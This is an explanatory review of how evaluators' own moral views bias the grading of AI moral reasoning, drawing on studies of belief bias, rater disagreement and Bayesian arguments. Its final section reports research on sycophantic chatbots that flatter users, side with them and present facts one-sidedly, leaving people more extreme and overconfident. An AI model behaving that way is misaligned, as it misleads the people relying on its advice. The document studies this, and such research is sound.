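# How evaluators' own values bias judgments of AI moral reasoning

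## How AI moral reasoning is graded

People ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral advice. To find out how good that advice is, researchers ask a model moral questions and have an evaluator grade the answers. The evaluator may be a person or another AI model, often working from a written list of criteria. People hold moral views, AI models pick up moral leanings in training, and whoever writes the criteria decides which considerations earn marks. Any of these can raise or lower a grade, and the effect is hard to detect because moral questions seldom come with a correct answer to check the grade against.

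### The verdict and the reasoning

A man has terminal cancer, and his family asks the doctor not to tell him. When Casellas, Guirro and Perini (2026) interviewed 18 Brazilian palliative-care physicians for *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, the moral conflict that came up most often was families blocking disclosure.

A language model given the case might recommend telling the man in one answer and respecting the family's wish in another. An answer's *verdict* is its conclusion about what one should do. Its *reasoning quality* is how well it finds, weighs and connects the relevant considerations, whatever its verdict.

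Either verdict can come with good or bad reasoning. A good argument for telling the patient could follow a clinical review, *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, and start from his right to information about his own condition, which includes the right to hand the matter over to somebody else. The doctor would therefore assure the family that the team respects their values, explain that it will not lie, and ask the man how he wants to receive news and through whom. A bad argument for the same verdict would be only that honesty is always best.

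On the other side, one relative in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, a study of Chinese families, expected the news to terrify a mother who already had mild depression. Someone arguing well for respecting the family would start from that sort of knowledge, ask whether the man has left such decisions to his relatives before, and settle what the doctor should do if he asks outright, rather than just assert that families know best. It would also be a mistake to reuse an argument that depends on a different patient's condition. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) includes a defence of a comforting lie to a dying woman whose late-stage dementia leaves her unable to process or use the truth. That argument has some force in her case but very little for a man whose mind is clear.

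Grading a verdict is quick because it only requires comparison with a reference answer, but grading the reasoning takes more work. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) split reasoning quality into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, combining them into a judgment, and noticing what information is missing. They also explain that matching people's verdicts proves little. Similarly, a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would credit it with understanding mathematics.

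Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish predicting what people think from reasoning under a moral theory. Let *q* be a moral question, *π* a population and *j* a judgment. Predicting what people think means estimating *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgments that the population would give. Reasoning under a moral theory *T* means producing a judgment *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the relevant features of *q*. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other, so Kierans and colleagues want evaluators to grade the reasoning and the final judgment separately.

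Models can also reach the same verdict through different reasoning. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 short medical dilemmas. The models split on 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. The researchers read the justifications in seven of the cases where every model had said no. The main justifications differed materially in two of them, but seven cases are too few to estimate how common this is.

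### What researchers have mostly graded

Researchers test the moral verdicts of language models more often than the reasoning behind them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 on the models' ethical competence. Researchers tested verdicts in all but one. In 52 (75%) they compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, ranging from crowd-workers' annotations to expert opinion. In 33 (48%) they asked the model for a justification, and in 27 (39%) they graded the quality of its reasoning. They checked whether a verdict was reasonable, that is, within acceptable moral bounds even if it matched no particular reference answer, in only 10 (15%).

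The 39% figure probably overstates how well papers from the period graded reasoning, because Snoswell and colleagues found that the quality checks were often nominal tests for consistency and made-up facts, or subjective human ratings. But the literature was doubling about every 14 months and later papers graded reasoning more often, so the share may well have risen since.

Good written reasoning does not show what produced it. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this in *Nature* in 2026 by separating moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, *moral performance* is producing morally appropriate outputs, while *moral competence* is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

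Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence. The first is what they call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this as an evaluator being unable to tell easily whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. The second is that moral questions have many dimensions, only some of which are relevant. For example, the answer should be affected by whether the man with cancer has ever said that he wants to know, but not by the day of the week. The third is pluralism. Moral norms vary across cultures and domains, and Haas and colleagues do not expect a clever test to remove that difficulty.

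An evaluator who grades reasoning quality sees only the text, and the model might be reciting an excellent argument. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in which researchers had checked whether a model's verdicts were actually based on the justifications it gave. A high grade for reasoning is therefore some evidence of competence, but weaker evidence than it appears to be.

### Why there is no answer key

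In arithmetic, a grader can eventually discover a false belief by checking the answer key, but most moral questions don't have one. Snoswell and colleagues adopt the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, which holds that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) applies the same idea to clinical decisions, where different values can lead to different and equally defensible choices. Still, if a model recommended that the doctor inform the man's employer instead of the man, a grader could fail that verdict without much philosophy. Judging between "tell him" and "respect the family" is harder because reasonable people can defend either choice.

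Evaluators often grade AI moral reasoning against a panel's opinion. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared the answers of physicians and three language models on 44 cases. It measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two parties agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Each group was fairly united, with a kappa of 0.77 among the physicians and 0.73 among the models, but each model's agreement with the physicians' consensus was between 0 and 0.32. The researchers took the physicians as the standard and adjusted the models until agreement reached 0.73 to 0.82, but those figures can't show that the physicians were right.

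Polling more people does not solve the problem either. Where views diverge, one has to combine them somehow, and different methods of combining give different results. The outcome may not even be consistent. Suppose three raters consider the terminal diagnosis:

| | He would want to know | If he would want to know, the doctor must tell him | The doctor must tell him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | yes | yes |
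| Rater B | yes | no | no |
| Rater C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A researcher who used the majority judgments as an answer key would have to mark a valid argument wrong.

Human consensus is a better standard for grading AI moral reasoning where people already agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) found that models matched human judgments on dilemmas with high consensus but failed to reflect the diversity of views where people disagreed strongly. Matching a single reference answer therefore tells an evaluator least in the hard cases.

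Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Snoswell and colleagues would give up on moral ground truth outside extreme cases and grade for reasonableness, judging whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range, reasons are adequate, similar cases are treated consistently, and mistakes are understandable. Kierans and colleagues would build a partial answer key, with experts recording which principles each moral theory endorses and how they apply. That could settle whether a Kantian argument against deceiving the patient follows from Kantian premises, but not whether to accept Kantianism. Grading for reasonableness still depends on the evaluator's values, because somebody has to decide which range is acceptable and which reasons are adequate.

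In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) try to do without an answer key almost entirely. They tested nine models in three simulated jobs, rewording each dilemma five ways and raising the stakes in five steps. They count a model as coherent if it keeps its verdict when only the wording changes, shifts in only one direction, if at all, as the stakes rise, gives much the same verdict on repeated runs, and never picks an option that every party considers worse. Rewording alone changed how often a model reached a verdict by as much as 99 percentage points. The test is a useful check on consistency that doesn't depend on raters' opinions. But it doesn't grade arguments, which someone would have to read, so a model could pass without giving any by following a crude rule, such as telling every patient unless everyone involved objects.

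### Raters, model judges and rubrics

Human evaluators are called *raters*. Lay raters are often crowd-workers paid per task, while expert raters may be ethicists or clinicians. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, nearly all the papers that graded reasoning quality relied on human raters.

A *model judge* is an AI model given another model's answer and instructions for grading it. It can grade thousands of answers at little cost, so it appeals to researchers who cannot pay people to read every answer.

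A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a rater or model judge uses to score an answer, as in the benchmark MoReBench. In the terminal diagnosis case, one criterion might award points for considering whether the patient has said how much he wants to know.

Graders can disagree even when they use the same rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, used one rubric to rate the same chatbots' responses to users at risk of suicide. They disagreed in 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings. The most common disagreement was also the most extreme, with GPT-4o rating a response as having high potential for harm and the clinician rating it as best practice in 46 pairs.

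Evaluators can also work in two formats. In *pointwise* grading they score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. In *pairwise* grading they choose the better of two answers. The format may matter a good deal for moral questions. A rater choosing between a "tell him" answer and a "respect the family" answer can hardly avoid thinking about which side is right, but has less room to take sides when both answers reach the same verdict.

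### Prior, agreement effect and expectancy effect

A *prior* is the view an evaluator held on the question before reading the answer. Priors on the terminal diagnosis case differ widely even within one city. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026) asked people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, whether a physician should withhold information from a patient at a family member's request. Among patients and their relatives, 43% agreed, compared with 28% of the general public and 11% of clinicians. A panel of clinicians would therefore have few raters who side with the family, while a panel of patients and relatives would be much closer to an even split.

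Priors also depend on how the rater interprets the question. "His cancer is terminal" gives both a diagnosis and a poor prognosis. In the same survey, 99% of clinicians wanted patients to learn their diagnosis, but only 7% wanted them to learn of a poor prognosis.

Suppose two raters grade the same well-argued "tell him" answer. One already thought that the doctor should tell, and the other thought that the family should decide. The first rater may give a higher mark because the verdict matches their prior view. A rise in a quality rating for this reason is called the *agreement effect*. But the second rater may have a better reason for the lower mark than disagreement with the verdict, such as an objection that the answer overlooked. We can't distinguish these two explanations from a single pair of marks.

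An *expectancy effect* is a shift in ratings caused by what the evaluator expects of the source or hopes the study will show. A rater who expects AI to be shallow on matters of death may read the same paragraph less generously under a chatbot's name than under a doctor's. *A moral Turing test* reports that participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, whatever the true source. A researcher who hopes a new model will beat an old one may rate the new model more generously. Unlike the agreement effect, an expectancy effect can lower or raise the ratings for both verdicts alike.

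### What depends on the grades

People use these grades to compare AI with human advisers. May told UAB Reporter that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that in the *New York Times* Ethicist column, and that such results have led many researchers to credit models with moral expertise. May thinks this conclusion goes too far. People could have preferred the AI because it gave better arguments or because it reached verdicts they agreed with more.

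Grades also inform decisions about safety. Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of moral competence would be key to deciding whether an AI system is safe to deploy, for instance to allocate organ transplants. An evaluator who mistakes agreement for competence would then approve a system partly because it shares the evaluator's opinions.

Biased grades may have their widest effect through training, because developers reward models for answers that score well. The scores need not come from people. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* describes Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, in which an AI model guided by written principles supplies the feedback. Snoswell and colleagues want to extend this sort of training to moral reasoning. Because recognising a good answer is generally easier than producing one, they propose collecting examples of good moral reasoning,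 training a verifier to identify it, and then using reinforcement learning to improve the model's own reasoning. Suppose the people who chose the examples mostly believed that the doctor should tell, and passed over good arguments for respecting the family. The verifier would learn to favour one verdict, the model would learn to give it, and the developers would record the change as an improvement in reasoning.

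## Why people rate arguments they agree with as better

Psychologists have measured the agreement effect for decades. They usually call it *belief bias* or *myside bias*, or *motivated reasoning* when people's judgments are driven by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Participants graded arguments and studies written by people, mostly on political questions, so the findings apply to AI answers only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because many of the questions were moral ones, such as abortion and the death penalty, and participants, like raters of AI moral reasoning, often had to judge how good an argument was regardless of what they thought of its conclusion.

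### How uneven scrutiny lowers a rating

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, proposed that people accept evidence for their own view at face value and scrutinize evidence against it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, developed this idea into a step-by-step model.

When a rater who thinks the doctor should tell the man with terminal cancer reads an argument for respecting the family's wish, the argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the rater's own view. The conclusion clashes with that view, so the rater searches memory for objections, and perhaps recalls a friend who resented not being told. The rater then combines any objections with other thoughts about the argument to settle on a mark. If the argument had supported telling the man, the rater would have skipped this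 search and could easily have missed an equally serious flaw. The rater need not intend to be unfair, and the objections may be good ones, but the rater looked for them on only one side.

Edwards and Smith tested this model against a simpler explanation, that people just have more material in memory supporting their own side. The model predicts that people will take longer to read an argument they disagree with and will have more thoughts about it, most of them objections. Under the simpler explanation, a person should have about the same number of thoughts whichever side the argument takes.

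Students at the University of Michigan first answered a survey about their opinions. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them rated 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. Each had a single premise and a conclusion, for example that the death penalty risks killing innocent people and the state should therefore abolish it. The instructions twice distinguished agreeing with a conclusion from finding the argument strong. On five of the seven issues, students still rated the argument against their view about half as strong as the argument for it, and they spent longer reading the opposing argument. They then had three minutes to write down their thoughts about each conclusion. On most of these five issues they wrote more when they disagreed with the conclusion, and on all five they raised more objections.

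The other two issues were the execution of murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. The students in the comparison held firm views on both, but they did not reliably rate arguments they agreed with as better. They had reported knowing less about these issues than about most of the others, and Edwards and Smith suspected that they were less motivated to refute arguments they disagreed with. If so, raters who disagree about an unfamiliar dilemma may still give fairly similar grades to reasoning about it.

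In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith controlled for differences in knowledge by choosing 85 Brown University students with similar scores on a test of facts about the death penalty. They gave all the students the same argument against it. Supporters of the penalty rated the argument as weaker than opponents did, and listed an average of 5.2 thoughts compared with 3.5 among opponents. Supporters with strong feelings gave it especially low ratings and raised more objections, though some of these were the same objection in different words.

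The reading times are stronger evidence for the model than the lists of thoughts, because the computer recorded them before each rating, while the students wrote their lists afterward. The objections they listed may differ from the ones that lowered their ratings. The arguments in the study took about 12 seconds to read, whereas a chatbot's answer to a moral question can run to several paragraphs. That gives raters who disagree with the answer more text to search for objections and raters who agree with it more to skim.

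Someone who already favours telling the patient may also fill in supporting points that the text never made and give the argument credit for them. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, tested this with a surprise memory test of 112 participants. If participants had been embellishing the arguments they liked, they should have been more likely to say they recognised supporting statements, including ones they had never read. Their beliefs clearly affected their ratings but had no consistent effect on their memory, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

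### How large the effect is

In the best-known experiment, Lord and colleagues picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 students. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither finding had the better method overall. Students rated how well each study had been conducted, from −8 to 8.

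Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people, using the same format and wording. The average ratings were as follows:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the penalty deters | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, each side rated the study it agreed with as better research. The gap was between 1.8 and 3.2 points on the 17-point scale.

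Lord and colleagues' more famous conclusion, that reading mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, has held up badly. Guess and Coppock got the same self-reported changes of opinion when they copied the original procedure, but when they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, an earlier study, found that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent. The agreement effect doesn't depend on polarisation, because a person can rate an unwelcome study lower and still be moved slightly by it.

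Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same uneven treatment with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and accepted them uncritically, but argued against those for the other side. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they sought out sources likely to agree with them. Because the arguments for and against differed in substance, a gap between one person's ratings of the two sides could come partly from the arguments themselves.

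The meta-analysis *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) excluded studies of that sort. It pooled the results of 51 experiments, with 18,815 American participants in total, in which people judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. The average correlation between how congenial the information was and how favourably people judged it was *r* = .245. In an experiment where half the participants see each version, this is a difference of about half a standard deviation. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (.235) and conservatives (.255).

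The average is well below the .643 that Ditto and colleagues give for the original death-penalty experiment. It may still be too high, since published studies averaged .266 and unpublished ones .139. Studies differed so much that the true effect in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about .49. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect for a particular panel and question, and anyone planning to grade AI moral reasoning would have to measure it in their own raters.

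Many of the pooled studies also measured something other than the agreement effect. In 27 of them, researchers changed the source of the information, for example by saying that Democrats or Republicans backed a welfare policy. In the other 24, they changed the content, which is closer to changing the verdict of a moral answer. The average effect in those 24 studies was .236, so the distinction made little difference to the size of the effect.

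Two critics, Jonathan Baron and John Jost, objected that researchers had tended to pick topics likely to provoke both sides equally, which partly explained why liberals and conservatives looked similar. They thought social psychologists were under pressure to portray the two sides as equivalent. They also argued that the studies did not show bias at all, because it is rational to judge new information by what one already believes. Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that few of the experimenters had set out to compare liberals with conservatives, and that the topics included most of the main disputes in American politics. That is reasonable, although nobody has a list of all political topics from which to draw a fair sample. For grading moral answers, the objection about rationality matters more than the similarity between the two sides, because if it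 is rational to mark down an argument for a conclusion one rejects, then much of the agreement effect is not an error.

### Agreement compared with argument quality

An effect of half a standard deviation is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of argument quality, which the ratings are supposed to measure. If quality affects ratings far more than agreement does, researchers could tolerate the agreement effect as noise.

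Deans-Browne and Singmann made this comparison in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025). Participants judged how true or false eight political claims were, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", and then rated one argument about each. Good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence. Bad ones used circular reasoning or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that 49 people had compared the arguments side by side beforehand, to check that the good ones seemed better.

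In the first experiment, participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but agreement affected their ratings roughly three times as much as quality did. The second experiment tested whether asking people for their opinions first had prompted them to use those opinions when rating. Half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the order made no apparent difference.

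The most striking evidence comes from the third experiment, which had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some of its arguments were inconsistent, beginning and ending with evidence for the conclusion but giving evidence against it in the middle. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions of such an argument used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. According to Hedrih, participants on both the left and the right rated the version that matched their politics higher. Better evidence can hardly explain this, since both versions contained the same evidence.

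Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) replicated the effect in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*. In their study, 152 Americans rated their beliefs on a seven-point scale and 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Each step towards believing a claim added 0.30 points to the rating of an argument for it and took 0.35 points off the rating of an argument against it. Across the whole belief scale, this makes an average difference of about 1.95 points. The largest difference due to argument quality was smaller, at 1.45 points between good arguments and appeals to authority.

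Agreement mattered about a third more than quality in the replication, rather than three times as much. In the memory study by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, the effects were 1.2 points for agreement and 0.68 for quality, a ratio of about 1.8. FORRT's replication atlas lists the 2024 experiment as successful, and the basic effect did appear again. But Deans-Browne and Singmann took part in all of these studies, which share many topics and arguments. A replication by an independent team using new materials would make the result more secure.

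The "three times" ratio also depends on the researchers' choices. It compares the most convinced believers with the most convinced disbelievers, and few people are at either extreme on every question. For a rater only one step from neutral, the score would shift by about a third of a point. The quality effect would also be larger if the bad arguments were worse. The ratio therefore applies to one set of arguments and one range of opinions, and doesn't show how much agreement would matter between two competent chatbot answers. Those answers probably differ less in quality than a good argument and an appeal to authority do, so agreement could matter relatively more.

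The replication's numbers show how agreement can reverse a ranking. In that study, agreement seemed to raise the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, although a signal detection analysis in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) suggested that people with stronger beliefs tell the two apart better. Suppose the same increments applied to the terminal diagnosis case, and that a neutral reader found both sides equally strong. A rater completely convinced that the doctor should tell would rate an argument for telling 1.95 points higher than an equally good argument against it. If the argument for telling merely cited an authority and the argument against it was a good one, the difference in quality would reduce that gap by 1.45 points, leaving the worse argument half a point ahead. For a rater one step less convinced,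 agreement would make a difference of only 1.3 points, and the better argument would be rated slightly higher.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier holds that people reason lazily when producing their own arguments but evaluate other people's more objectively, so debate tends to improve conclusions. The experiments support part of this, since participants in all of them preferred good arguments to bad ones, even when they disagreed with the conclusion. But a rater also needs to give equally good arguments the same mark whichever side they support, and participants didn't do that.

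### Moral principles and expert judges

On moral questions, raters can also favor the side they agree with by choosing which principle to apply. In 2009 Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro, David Tannenbaum and Peter Ditto reported experiments in which people decided whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save many others. Some read about Chip Ellsworth III, whose name suggested he was white and whose death would save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Others read about Tyrone Payton, whose name suggested he was black and whose death would save members of the New York Philharmonic. Liberals were more willing to endorse the sacrifice when the victim was Chip. In another scenario, about civilian deaths in war, conservatives were more accepting when American forces caused the deaths than when Iraqi forces did.

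Participants could always justify their verdicts with a respectable principle, either that saving more lives is better or that one must not use a person as a means. A rater grading a moral answer can do the same. The rater can mark down an argument for respecting the family because it neglects the patient's rights, or an argument for telling the patient because it ignores the harm the news would do. Both criticisms sound like objections to the reasoning. To test whether the rater applies them fairly, someone would have to check whether the rater also deducts marks for the same omission in arguments whose verdict they agree with.

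Hiring experts may not avoid the problem. In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented familiar moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, as if they were choosing principles to fit the verdicts they had just given. In a follow-up, encouraging philosophers to reflect did not remove the effects of order and wording. Neither study measured the agreement effect, but both count against the idea that philosophical training makes a person's principles independent of their verdicts. A rater who adjusts principles to fit verdicts is likely to have trouble grading the two separately.

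Peer review provides more direct evidence about experts. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript that described the same procedure but different results. Reviewers judged the manuscript more harshly when its results went against their own theoretical position. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* describes two further cases from that period. Liberal psychologists rated a manuscript higher in quality when its results were favourable to a leftist group. Ethics boards approved research proposals less often when the hypothesis was discrimination against white men rather than against ethnic minorities.

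The reviewers in Mahoney's experiment knew how to assess a method. Expertise may even help a reviewer who wants to find a flaw, since experts know where flaws usually are. Taber and Lodge found that opinions hardened most among the participants who knew most about politics. But an expert may also have good reason to distrust an unexpected result. Mahoney's experiment could not distinguish a prejudiced reviewer from an experienced one who had seen many surprising findings turn out to be wrong.

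### When disagreement is a good reason for a low mark

In 1993, Jonathan Koehler found that scientists gave higher marks to research that agreed with their beliefs, and he offered a defence of this agreement effect. If a scientist has good grounds for rejecting a result, the fact that a study reached that result is some evidence that the study went wrong. For example, a physicist can conclude that plans for a perpetual motion machine contain an error before finding it.

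It can be correct to rate a study lower because it contradicts what you believe. Suppose that half of all studies on a question are good, that good studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that bad ones reach it 50% of the time. A scientist who is 90% confident in a hypothesis reads a study that rejects it. A good study would reject it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a bad one with a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, the chance that the study is good is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%. If the study had supported the hypothesis, the chance would have been about 62%.

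The study should also reduce the scientist's confidence in the hypothesis, from 90% to 79%. But if the scientist first lowers the chance that the study is good to 26%, and then uses that lower figure to decide how far to revise the hypothesis, confidence falls only to 85%. Using the lower figure this way is a mistake because it counts the 90% twice, once to discredit the study and again as the starting point for the revision. A person who treats every unwelcome study this way will change their mind too slowly.

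This is the main reply that Ditto and colleagues gave to Baron and Jost. Bayes' theorem can be written as

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The prior already has its own place in the formula. Ditto and colleagues therefore argue that people should assess the new evidence by independent standards, such as the quality of the method, and let the prior enter only afterwards. Somebody who judged evidence solely by whether it fitted their beliefs could never discover that the beliefs were wrong. They also asked 401 Americans about findings of this kind, and more than 90% considered each one an example of bias. That tells us how people use the word, but it can't settle whether the judgments were irrational.

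The reply is right about double counting but goes a little too far. As the arithmetic shows, a prior can legitimately affect one's estimate of a study's quality, as long as one doesn't then feed that estimate back into the revision as if it were independent. Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, tried to work out when favouring one's own side is rational. They write the likelihood ratio the other way up, as *x*, the probability of the argument if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. A smaller *x* means a stronger argument for the claim. A person who gives the claim a prior probability *b* perceives the argument as having the ratio

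*x*′ = 2*x*(1 − *b*)^γ / (*b*^γ + (1 − *b*)^γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls the shape of the distortion. A neutral person, with *b* = 0.5, sees the argument as it is. Take γ = 0.5 and an argument that should double the odds of the claim. Someone who is 90% confident in the claim will perceive it as quadrupling the odds, while someone who is only 10% confident will perceive it as raising them by a third. With a weaker argument, the doubter may even count it as evidence against the claim it supports.

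Baccini and Hartmann justify the distortion by supposing that the person learns two things at once, the argument and the fact that the claim fits with the rest of what they believe. If the fit is real evidence for the claim and is new to the person, the extra credit is rational. But the person has usually thought about the fit already. Baccini and Hartmann themselves note that it also helps determine the prior, and if it has, counting it again gives it too much weight. Another problem with their model is that the person's final opinion depends on the order in which the arguments arrive, so two people with the same starting opinion could read the same two arguments in different orders and end up disagreeing.

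Edwards and Smith offer a different defence, based on effort. Looking for flaws takes time, so it makes sense to look where they are likely, and an argument for an improbable conclusion probably has one. They add that this holds only if people formed their beliefs rationally, which they doubt is always true of views on abortion or gay rights. Repeating one objection in different words is not rational either. Even where the defence works, it suits someone deciding what to believe better than someone comparing answers. A rater who searches for flaws only in answers they disagree with can't use the flaws they find to judge how those answers compare with the rest.

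Whether this bias is a problem therefore depends largely on what the rating is for. Hahn and Harris (2014), reviewing what psychologists mean by "bias", point out that the word need not imply an error. In statistics, a biased estimate is off in a consistent direction, but it can still be more accurate overall than an unbiased one if it varies less. A rater with sound moral views might likewise predict which answers are right more accurately by relying on those views. But a grade for reasoning quality is supposed to give other people information about the answer that they couldn't get from the rater's opinions alone.

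Suppose eight of ten raters think the doctor should tell, and each gives somewhat lower marks to arguments for the other side. Each might defend those marks as a reasonable inference. A developer then averages the marks, finds that "tell him" answers score higher, and concludes that telling has the better arguments. But the raters' opinion influenced the marks, so treating the marks as evidence for that opinion is double counting, even if no individual rater was irrational. Adding more raters with the same prior would make the average more precise without making the conclusion any better founded.

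### Whether the defence works in ethics

The perpetual motion case is easy because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. Moral arguments usually work by weighing reasons, and a good reason can be outweighed. If a daughter knows that the news would terrify her depressed mother, the doctor has a real reason to withhold it, even if the doctor ought to tell the mother anyway. Someone who is certain that telling her is right can infer that an argument for withholding the news is wrong somewhere, perhaps in how it weighs the reasons, but not that it missed or misdescribed any relevant considerations. Disagreement with the verdict could therefore justify a lower mark for weighing, but it gives little reason to lower the other marks.

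The defence also requires the rater to have good grounds for the prior. We can check whether a weather forecaster's confidence is justified by seeing whether it rains. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that we have no such independent check on moral expertise. We mostly decide whether somebody is a reliable judge of moral questions by comparing their judgments with our own. A researcher who recruits raters with "good moral judgment" may therefore just be recruiting people who agree with the researcher.

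Tests can check whether a rater gets the facts of a case right, reasons validly, and applies the same principle when it leads to an unwelcome conclusion. These tests could expose a bad judge, but people on both sides of a moral dispute can pass them. They also don't show that a rater's past moral judgments were right, as a forecaster's record does for predictions.

Some moral priors are still less doubtful than others. The agreement effect is easiest to defend for verdicts that nearly everyone rejects, such as informing the man's employer instead of the man, but raters hardly differ on those, so the effect causes little trouble. It is much harder to defend when the choice is between telling the man and respecting his family. Raters on each side can mark down the other side's argument because its conclusion seems wrong to them. Both would be following the physicist's reasoning, but at most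 one side could be right about what the doctor should do, and neither has a track record like a forecaster's to show which.

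## How people rate moral answers from AI

### Answers that take the rater's side

People rate an AI's moral advice more highly when it takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The researchers publicly recorded their plans beforehand. A *sycophantic* AI flatters its users or agrees with them too readily.

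In the first two experiments, participants imagined being somebody in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that this person was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticised the person's behaviour, and rated its quality from 1 to 7. In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

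Participants rated replies higher when the replies took their side. The differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes and 0.46 points in the real ones, or about 9 to 15%.

A friendlier tone doesn't seem to explain this. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and this made no reliable difference to its rated quality. Better reasoning is also an unlikely explanation, because the supportive replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, which is relevant to a dispute between two people.

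But these participants were judging their own case, or imagining that they were. Someone who hears that they wronged a friend may dislike the reply because it is embarrassing or means they owe an apology. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference in ratings comes from the agreement effect and how much from self-interest. A rater grading advice about a stranger's terminal diagnosis has less at stake, so the effect could be smaller.

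Participants also rated how far they had been in the right, but only after reading the AI's reply or finishing the chat. By then the AI had changed their views. On a seven-point scale, those who got support rated themselves 1.03 to 2.07 points further in the right than those who got criticism. The ratings therefore don't show what participants believed beforehand.

Political conversations involve less self-interest, and researchers can ask people's opinions beforehand. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated how strongly they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one the researchers had told to validate their beliefs, or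 one meant to challenge them.

People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. They may have been right about the challenging chatbots, which were meant to argue against them. Their opinion of the validating ones is harder to defend, because those chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting the facts one-sidedly. Cheng and colleagues similarly noticed that participants often called a chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had merely echoed them. A rubric that asks raters whether a moral answer is balanced could therefore measure agreement instead of balance. For example, a rater who thinks the doctor should tell the patient may see no bias in an answer that never mentions the family's reasons.

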